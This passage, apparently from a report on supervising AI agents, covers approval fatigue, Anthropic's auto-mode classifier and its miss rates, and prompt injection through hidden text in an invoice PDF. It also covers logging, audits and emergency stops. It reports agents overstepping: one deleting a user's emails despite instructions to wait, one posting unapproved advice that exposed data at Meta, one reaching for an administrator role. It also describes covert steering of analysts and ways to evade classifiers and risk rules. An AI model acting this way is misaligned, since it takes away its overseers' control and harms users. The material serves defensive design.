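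Many users have turned off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, often one so broad that it allowed almost anything. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

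Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

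Reviewers of finished code also approve more of it over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could better agents or reviewers learning which agents to trust.

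Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

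In a survey of volunteers, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. The survey relied on self-reports and can't establish causation. Still, the results give companies little reason to expect that a training course about past incidents will make developers review actions much more closely.

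### When asking less often catches more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is limited, so an approval gate that sends more actions to a person can be less safe. It compares a gate that sends five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and expects to approve, so a dangerous request is likely to get through.

Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate the effect of sending a reviewer fewer requests. Suppose a clerk catches 17% of the harmful requests among the first 50 she reviews each day and 5% of those among the rest. If the gate sends her 200 requests, with the harmful ones spread evenly, she catches 8% of the harmful ones. If fixed rules instead send her only the 40 riskiest requests, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, she catches 13.6% of all harmful requests (17% of 80%) in a fifth of the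 time. The shorter list is better as long as it includes at least 47% of the harmful requests. Both catch rates are very low, so reducing the number of requests is only part of a solution.

Yan's experiment, in which participants preferred "ask" rules, gives another reason for caution. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, each using one of three permission designs. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participant had set, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

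| Design | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended. Among only the participants in the original assignment, the gap between writing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

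In the middle row, the model could only allow an action or refer it to the person, so the row doesn't test automated blocking. The model referred all seven cases of overreach. Participants in that group therefore saw ten requests and approved nearly half of the seven that were overreach. People who had to find the same seven among 18 requests did no worse. Fewer and better-chosen requests did not make participants stricter, at least in a study that took about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for fatigue.

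Yan can't explain why the people who wrote rules approved so much, though some may have felt that writing the rules had already protected them. The comparison is not entirely fair to them, because they saw only the requests that their own "ask" rules produced. Participants reported similarly high levels of control under all three designs, so a customer's sense of control is a poor measure of how well a product protects them. Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome, and approving a lounge pass is a less clear failure than approving a theft would be. Almost everyone, for example, let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight.

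### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how auto mode sorts actions in three steps. It always allows the agent to read and search files, because this changes nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since developers can usually undo them. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Auto mode ignores any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so an old, careless rule doesn't bypass the classifier.

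The classifier is itself a language model with a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logs. Its first stage answers yes or no immediately and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information at length and often allows the action.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Real overreach missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
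|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions, but it more than doubles the miss rate for overreach. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples, of which about nine were missed. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it sometimes treated a phrase like "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A classifier would have the same difficulty judging what a manager has authorised by telling an invoice agent to "clear the backlog by Friday".

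The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and injected text in a file can't mislead it directly. A separate probe scans incoming text and warns the agent if the text looks like an injection.

However, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this drawback for a coding agent. It would be a serious weakness in the invoice agent, where the most important question about a payment is whether the account number came from the supplier register or from a stranger's PDF. The invoice agent also starts when an email arrives, so there may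 be no user message about the payment for the classifier to compare it with. A business would need ordinary software to record the source of each value, as CaMeL does, and couldn't assume that the 89% figure would apply to its invoice agent.

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. The user isn't involved until there have been three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, when Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier never approves, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. In one case at Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing records, and auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to use a role with full administrative control.

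When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false blocks produces more false blocks than correct ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates in the table, auto mode blocks about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six is correct. False blocks do little harm to a coding agent's work, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. A company could also send blocked actions to a person, who would have 48 to review and would know that about one in six was dangerous. That person would not see the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

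### Attacks and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used a first set of successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

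The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging because it suggests that the gains extend beyond the examples Anthropic used. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate for real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate could be much higher against an attacker who studies the current version, as Rehberger's attack on auto mode suggests. Yan cites an independent stress test of automated permission systems with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

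The results from Apollo and from Trajectory Labs' injection test come from artificial attacks, so Anthropic also looked at real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

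This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm per session would be the same in both modes. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates. The real sessions are mainly a sign that auto mode's advantage in the experiment does not reverse in practice.

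### Advice in medicine and office work

In the coding studies, people often approved actions without looking closely. Even people who look closely can trust the system too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Automation bias affected doctors before language models existed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 analysis of medical studies, which found that wrong advice from software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

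Experiments with language models have found something similar, although the advice often helps overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

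When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. Accounts departments face a similar danger, because a forged invoice with a matching letter from the "bank" is more convincing than a request alone, even though the same fraudster may have written both documents.

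The study closest to office work is an experiment by three Anthropic researchers, published in October 2026 and described in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to argue for one option, chosen at random, without distorting the data.

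The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When an analyst had already stated a preference, the analyst switched in 60% of cases if the agent argued against it, compared with 6% if the agent agreed. Afterwards, 77% of analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation, but only 15% named the AI as their source. About half of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

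Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also had a smaller effect on the analysts' final recommendation. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not, and that the main statistical test fell short of the usual threshold. The experiment covered only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases*. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can steer professionals without their noticing, but it doesn't show how often they would accept a false claim.

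Five other experiments did use false claims. TecnoAndroid reports that Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions with deliberately wrong hints from an AI. People became much less willing to answer "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the hints, while their confidence nearly doubled.

The pattern therefore extends well beyond coding. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with people who approve payments, so the size of the effect in an accounts department is unknown. Finance staff have long experience of fraud and may be more suspicious than software testers, but they handle long runs of similar, honest requests, and Anthropic's testers did worst under those conditions.

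### Automated by default, people where the loss is large

The main argument for automated review is that it catches more dangerous actions than people do in practice. Few users read every prompt, and many have switched the prompts off. A classifier that misses 11% or even 17% of dangerous actions is much better than a person who misses 86%, and its performance doesn't vary with the time of day. Automated review also saves time, which may be why businesses adopt it readily. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes, although the most active developers may be the ones who chose it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

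The case for keeping human reviewers depends on their reviewing high-stakes actions carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who carefully checks every action might lose protection by switching to it. It repeated the advice to review high-stakes changes in August, after the experiment. This advice is consistent with the results, because the experiment measured how people handle a stream of prompts. A company can organize review differently, for example by giving a finance manager three important decisions a day, with the records in front of her and time to make phone calls.

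People can also get information that a classifier can't. The person who told the system to "clear the backlog" knows what she meant, and a clerk can ask a supplier whether it has really changed banks. A classifier's failures can also spread further than a person's. A tired clerk approves one bad payment, but an attacker who finds a weakness in a widely used classifier can exploit it against many companies on the same day.

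Where each kind of review belongs depends on the amounts at stake. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 89% of bad actions in the accounts department, an optimistic figure given what auto mode doesn't see.

| Action | Average loss with no review | Left after automated review | Prevented by a person who catches 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine £1,500 payment, one in 10,000 fraudulent | £0.15 | Under 2p | Under 2p |
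| First £1,500 payment to a new payee, one in 100 fraudulent | £15 | £1.65 | About £1.50 |
| Emailed change of bank details, one in 100 forged, £60,000 at risk | £600 | £66 | About £59 |

The first kind of action does not justify any of a person's time. The second justifies a £1 review but not a £10 telephone call. For a change of bank details, the £10 call is worthwhile even after a very good automated reviewer has checked the request. If the automated reviewer detects fewer than 89% of forged emails, as seems likely, the call is worth even more. These calculations assume that the person and the software make different mistakes, which is reasonable for a telephone call but doubtful if the person only glances at the same screen.

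### Remedies for inattention

Researchers have tested several ways to make people more careful, with mixed results. Some of the strongest evidence is for putting better information on the approval screen. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where fuller screens halved the approval of harmful requests, people also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger, compared with 57.1% with the plain prompt. However, they rated their workload at 43.0 on a standard scale instead of 27.3, which is acceptable for a few decisions a day but hard to sustain for hundreds. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to let through four of the riskiest types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

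Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the advice is easier than doing the task alone. In a medical trial cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations. An approval screen should therefore make facts easy to check, for instance by linking an account number to its entry in the register, rather than rely on a paragraph about why the payment is safe.

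Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the system's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the protection is far from complete. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had all written down their own answers first, yet they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed and was wrong. The analysts who had stated a preference gave it up more than half the time when the agent argued against it. For the invoice agent, the method is easy enough to use anyway on important decisions. The approval screen could hide the automated reviewer's verdict until the finance manager has recorded her own.

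Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped in the five experiments with false hints. This suggests that a company can't fix the problem by telling clerks they will be held responsible for what they approve. Letting people write their own rules made protection worse in Yan's experiment, at least with four broad categories.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes other measures that still need testing. A company would cap each reviewer's workload, and slow down low-priority agents or add reviewers when the queue grows too long. It would also reserve some decisions for people. To test the reviews, it would plant known errors among real requests and count how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

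Planted errors are the most practical of these for a business, because real fraud is too rare to provide a reliable catch rate. Suppose an internal auditor adds 20 fake payments to the finance manager's requests over several months, some to new payees and others to recently changed accounts, and the software blocks them all before they reach the bank. If she stops 18, her catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. If she stops only three, the company should send her fewer requests or redesign the approval screen before it relies on her to approve large payments.

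## Monitoring, stopping and undoing

A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful payments still misses one in ten, and in the invoice example nobody reviews routine payments before they go out. The company therefore also has to find harmful actions after the agent has taken them, stop the agent and repair as much of the damage as possible. Speed matters because the company's potential losses grow until someone stops the agent.

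### What to record

If the agent has paid invoice 4711 but the supplier says no money has arrived, an auditor needs more than the payment record to find out why. David C advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

| Record | For invoice 4711 | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The supplier's email, the PDF and the full prompt | Whether hidden text reached the model |
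| Outputs | Everything the model wrote | Where the agent first went wrong |
| Tool calls | Each request, its values and its result, including refusals | Which account number the agent used and where it came from |
| Identities | The agent, its version and permissions, and the email that started the task | Whose text the agent was working on |
| Approvals | Who approved, what the screen displayed and how long the decision took | Whether a person had a fair chance to object |

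The identity record needs to show what started each task, as well as the agent's name. In the hypothetical case of the procurement agent, the attacker's actions looked normal because they all ran under the agent's trusted identity. If each entry also identifies the email that started the task, an auditor can find everything the agent did after reading that email.

Approval records can also help show whether reviewers are checking the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. For example, a finance manager who approves a batch of 171 payments in 20 seconds can't have read it. If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy allows.

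Agents produce a lot of text, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that much of it is repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. They add that tools may act where the company does not monitor them. The invoice agent's log can contain a payment request, for example, but only the bank's records show whether the money moved. The agencies therefore recommend comparing an agent's reports with the logs of independent systems. In the accounts department, ordinary software could compare the bank statement with the agent's log every morning. Someone should immediately investigate any payment that appears in only one.

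### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own logs can destroy the evidence of an attack by following instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't belong to the group with authority over those logs.

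The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. SANS and Amazon's cloud business recommend sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter, Help Net Security reports. In the invoice example, the software that carries out the tool calls should write the log entries. It can record each request before carrying it out and add the result afterwards, so that a crash in between still leaves a record of the request.

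An agent's own account of events is a poor substitute for a log. After the OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails, she reminded it of her instruction to wait and asked whether it remembered. It answered that it did and that it had broken her rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question had repeated the instruction, so the model could have given the same answer even if, as Yue believes, the original was no longer in its prompt. A log of the prompts would have shown whether the original was still there.

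### What failed calls can reveal

An attacker will probably have to try several versions of an injection before one works, so David C suggests looking for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a PDF with hidden text telling it to edit a supplier's bank details. The agent requests the change, and the software rejects it because the agent isn't allowed to make it. The failed call is suspicious because the agent had no ordinary reason to make it, and staff can use the log to find the PDF the agent had just read. The company can then block the sender and search its mailbox for similar files before the fraudster tries something the agent is allowed to do.

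The better the attack, the less warning the company gets. If each new version has a 2% chance of working, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that the first ten all fail. If each has a 50% chance, half the time the first one works and no earlier failure warns the company. A fraudster can also buy the same product, practise on it and send the company only the finished version. Failed calls are therefore most useful for detecting people who experiment on the company's own system.

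Some attacks fail without producing a failed call, because the model ignores the hidden text and processes the invoice as usual. A scanner that flags suspicious text can help find these. Ordinary mistakes also produce failed calls, such as when the agent leaves out a required field. Grouping failed calls by sender makes it easier to tell attacks from mistakes. Three failed calls in a week across 300 suppliers may mean nothing, but three after emails from the same supplier are a good reason to phone that supplier.

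### Baselines and the first 30 days

Other alerts depend on a baseline, a record of what the agent normally does. Detection systems designed for human users are a poor guide to what is normal for an agent. The SANS and AWS specialists point out that an older system, working as designed, can flag a coding agent as suspicious because it runs many processes at once. They advise companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules.

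Help Net Security notes that the highest-risk agents are running while the baseline data accumulates. With a daily cap of £20,000, an attack on the invoice agent that nobody noticed for 30 days could cost up to £600,000. The attack might also become part of the baseline, and the system would then treat it as normal. Thirty days may also be too short for accounting work, because they usually include a month-end but may not include a quarter-end. The first busy quarter-end could then set off a series of false alarms.

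Fixed rules can cover much of the gap because they don't need past data. Software can raise an alert from the first day if the agent tries to edit bank details, pay an account that isn't in the supplier register or delete a log. Refusal by default also works while the baseline is incomplete. Even better, the company can collect the 30 days of data while the finance manager still releases every payment.

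Once the baseline exists, the company has to choose how far the agent may depart from it before an alert goes off. Suppose the agent sends an average of 20 emails a day, with a standard deviation of five, and the alert goes off above 35. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, chance alone will set it off on about 0.13% of days, or about once every two years. But a company that monitors 50 such measures can expect a false alarm about every 15 days. If it lowers each threshold to two standard deviations, it can expect more than one a day, and staff may start to dismiss alerts as automatically as they approve prompts. Real business data tends to have more extreme days than a normal distribution, so false alarms would probably be more frequent than this.

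Alerts of this kind detect sudden changes. A fraudster who gets one £1,900 payment a week past the agent barely affects any daily total, so someone has to find those payments by checking finished work.

### What an audit by sample can find

An auditor can check a sample of payments against the original invoices and orders. If a share *p* of all payments is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* payments includes at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, checking 500 gives a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Reaching 95% takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 checks. This is the rule of three again, used here to choose a sample size rather than to interpret a test with no failures.

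| Payments checked | 1 in 100 is bad | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Random audits are therefore good at finding common errors, such as an agent regularly misreading part-deliveries, but poor at finding rare fraud. If one routine payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, as in the earlier examples, 500 checks at £1 each will probably find no fraud.

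The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad payment in the sample. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, an auditor who recognises only half of the bad ones has a 22% chance of finding one in 500 checks. The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. If the company made 4,000 payments in the month and four were bad, 500 checks would have a slightly better chance, about 41%. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 2,100 checks, more than half of all the payments.

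If an auditor checks 500 payments and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500, or six bad payments in 1,000, so the audit hasn't shown that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Finding a single bad payment can help the auditor find many more. If the agent misread one supplier's invoice layout, the auditor can search the log for every other invoice with that layout. If the payment was fraudulent, the auditor can search for every other payment to the same account.

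### Random and risk-weighted samples

An auditor who knows where trouble is likely can find many more problems with the same number of checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritising high-risk incidents, including those where a safeguard triggered or a human reviewer rejected an action. In accounts, the auditor might also check new payees, recently changed bank accounts and amounts just below the £2,000 limit.

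Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, and these risky payments make up a tenth of the total but include 80% of the bad ones. Eight in 1,000 risky payments are then bad. Checking 500 of them gives a 98% chance of finding at least one bad payment, compared with 39% for a random sample of 500 from all payments.

The auditor checks only the payments that the rules classify as risky, so a fraudster who learns the rules, perhaps because he works for the company, can avoid review by keeping every payment out of that group.

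| How the auditor chooses 500 payments | 80% of bad payments are in the risky group | All bad payments are outside it |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all payments | 39% | 39% |
| All from the risky group | 98% | 0% |
| 400 from the risky group, 100 from the rest | 96% | 11% |

The mixed sample loses only two percentage points if the auditor's assumptions are right. If they are wrong, the chance is only 11% in a single month but rises to about 74% over a year of monthly audits. The random part also lets the auditor estimate how many payments are bad overall. An auditor who finds four bad payments among 500 risky ones can't report that 0.8% of all payments are bad, because the other nine-tenths of payments may be much cleaner.

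### Watching instead of approving

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people do this in the coding agent Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

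Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A beginner who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when necessary. On this view, being in a position to intervene is what matters, and requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. People who answer long runs of prompts have low catch rates, which supports at least the claim about mandatory approval.

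The figures are weaker evidence that the new strategy is better supervision. They are averages across users with similar experience, so they don't establish that the people who approve automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Beginners may approve each action mainly because that was the default at the time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

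When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had all the help they needed (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

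Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The interruption rate alone therefore can't measure the quality of supervision. The share of harmful actions that people stop in time when they are watching would be more informative, but Anthropic's study doesn't estimate it.

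*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of coding agents, found a rather different pattern of intervention. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure, so they mostly let the agent finish and then told it what was wrong. The agents in this study rarely asked for clarification, whereas Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The two studies covered different users and measured these events differently. A difference between products can't explain all of the gap, because about 69% of the data in *SWE-chat* came from Claude Code.

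Correcting finished work is reasonable when someone reads the code before anyone uses it, but mistakes still get through. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code in a change, Baumann and colleagues found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line as in code that people wrote alone. Users kept more of the agent's code in these sessions than in those where they shared the writing, which could mean the code suited them better or they examined it less.

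Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emails to customers. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers these estimates upper bounds. Watching and interrupting may be enough for reversible actions, which are the great majority. Irreversible ones need a check beforehand, because an interruption would come too late. The invoice agent is likely to have a larger share of irreversible actions than a coding agent, and it runs at night, when nobody is watching.

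### A stop command that went to the model

Yue, Meta's safety director, was watching her email agent when it went wrong, but it removed hundreds of emails from her inbox before she could kill its processes by hand, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

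Yue may have had a stop command available all along. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* quotes a reply telling her that the single word "stop" makes the agent abandon its current task, and that the user must repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Yue's screenshots show her typing "do not do that" and several variations on "stop", but never the word alone. If the reply was right, the software would have recognised "stop" by itself as a command, but it passed what she wrote to the model as text to interpret.

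A stop control that depends on exact wording is badly designed for someone in a panic. A business needs a control that works without the model's cooperation and that the person on duty can reach from anywhere. For example, an accounts clerk should have a button that suspends an invoice agent, be able to press it without explaining why, and have pressed it at least once in a drill.

After the incident, the OpenClaw agent added a rule to its memory file requiring explicit approval before any bulk change. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that such a file survives when earlier text is condensed, so the rule is less likely to disappear than Yue's message was. But the agent can edit the file, and nothing outside the model enforces the rule.

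### Stopping in order

Pressing the button should set off several steps, since stopping the model's next output may leave other things running.

1. **Suspend the agent's sessions.** This includes tasks waiting in a queue and any sub-agents it has started, which could otherwise carry on with the same work.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** An attacker who has copied a key can use it even after the session has ended.
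3. **Block outgoing traffic.** A program that the agent started earlier may still be sending data.
4. **Disable its tools and freeze its state.** Other agents may use the same tools and make the same mistake. Investigators will also need the prompt, the memory and the list of unfinished tasks as they were when the agent stopped.
5. **Restore the data.** The backup must be in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, or the agent could have damaged it too.

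Under the SANS and AWS guidance, as reported by Help Net Security, the containment steps all start at the same time, along with tighter limits on data access and more detailed logging. Software can do this almost instantly, so the order matters mainly when people carry out the steps by hand. Restoring data should still wait until someone knows what happened. If a malicious sentence is in a supplier's notes field and also in the backup, the restarted agent will read it again.

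Restoring everything can also be wasteful. If the agent creates 150 entries a day and someone discovers on Thursday that it made a bad one on Monday, returning the accounts to Sunday night's backup would also remove about 450 good entries. With a complete log, the clerk can reverse only the bad entry and anything that depended on it. A full restoration makes more sense when the damage is widespread or nobody can tell which records are affected.

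For the invoice agent, someone also has to telephone the bank, because suspending the agent doesn't recall a payment that has already gone out.

The guidance also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. The specialists argue that an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning the way a person might. The company could set a breaker to suspend the invoice agent after three refused calls linked to the same sender, or five payments within ten minutes. False stops are fairly cheap, since most invoices can wait until morning. If each one costs £40 of a clerk's time, and stopping an attack after the first £2,000 payment saves the remaining £18,000 of the daily cap, one correct stop saves as much as 450 false ones cost. A fraudster who knew the rules could set off the breaker to hold up the company's payments, so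 someone should be able to restart the agent quickly once the cause is clear.

When a person has to take over from an agent, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring the time until someone acknowledges the alert, the time until they have competent control, and the actions the agent takes before then. Suppose an alert arrives at 2 a.m., the manager on call answers at 2.20, and she finally logs in and finds the right control at 2.50. An agent making ten payments an hour will have made about eight more by then. A drill can reveal that most of the delay comes from something mundane, such as a forgotten password. If an incident exposes a weakness in the agent's controls, the company should restart the agent with fewer powers.

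### When the agent has already finished

In a 2026 incident at Meta, stopping the agent after it had posted its advice would not have helped, because an employee made the harmful changes. The Information first reported the case, using an internal incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and the resulting changes gave engineers access to sensitive company and user data they were not permitted to view.

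The access lasted almost two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. A spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that a notice had identified the post as coming from a bot. Meta said that no user data was mishandled. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that, according to Meta's report, other unspecified problems also contributed to the exposure.

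The Meta agent overstepped by publishing a single forum post, which most companies would classify as a low-impact action. An alert based on the agent's behaviour might not have detected anything, and revoking its credentials afterwards would not have reversed the change that widened access. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Monitoring therefore also has to cover the systems that people change on an agent's advice. An alert when access suddenly widened would have been more useful than one about the post.

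The same could happen in the accounts department. The invoice agent can't edit bank details, but it could tell the clerk that a supplier's new account has passed every check, and the clerk could make the change herself. The log would then show the change under her name. If the register also records why she made it and which message she relied on, an auditor can find other changes that followed the same advice.

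Meta could restore the earlier access settings, but it could not make people forget what they had read. According to Engadget, a source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or that the data had become public. A company can usually support such a statement only if it records who opened which files. Otherwise, it has to assume that every exposed file was opened and misused.

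### What cannot be undone

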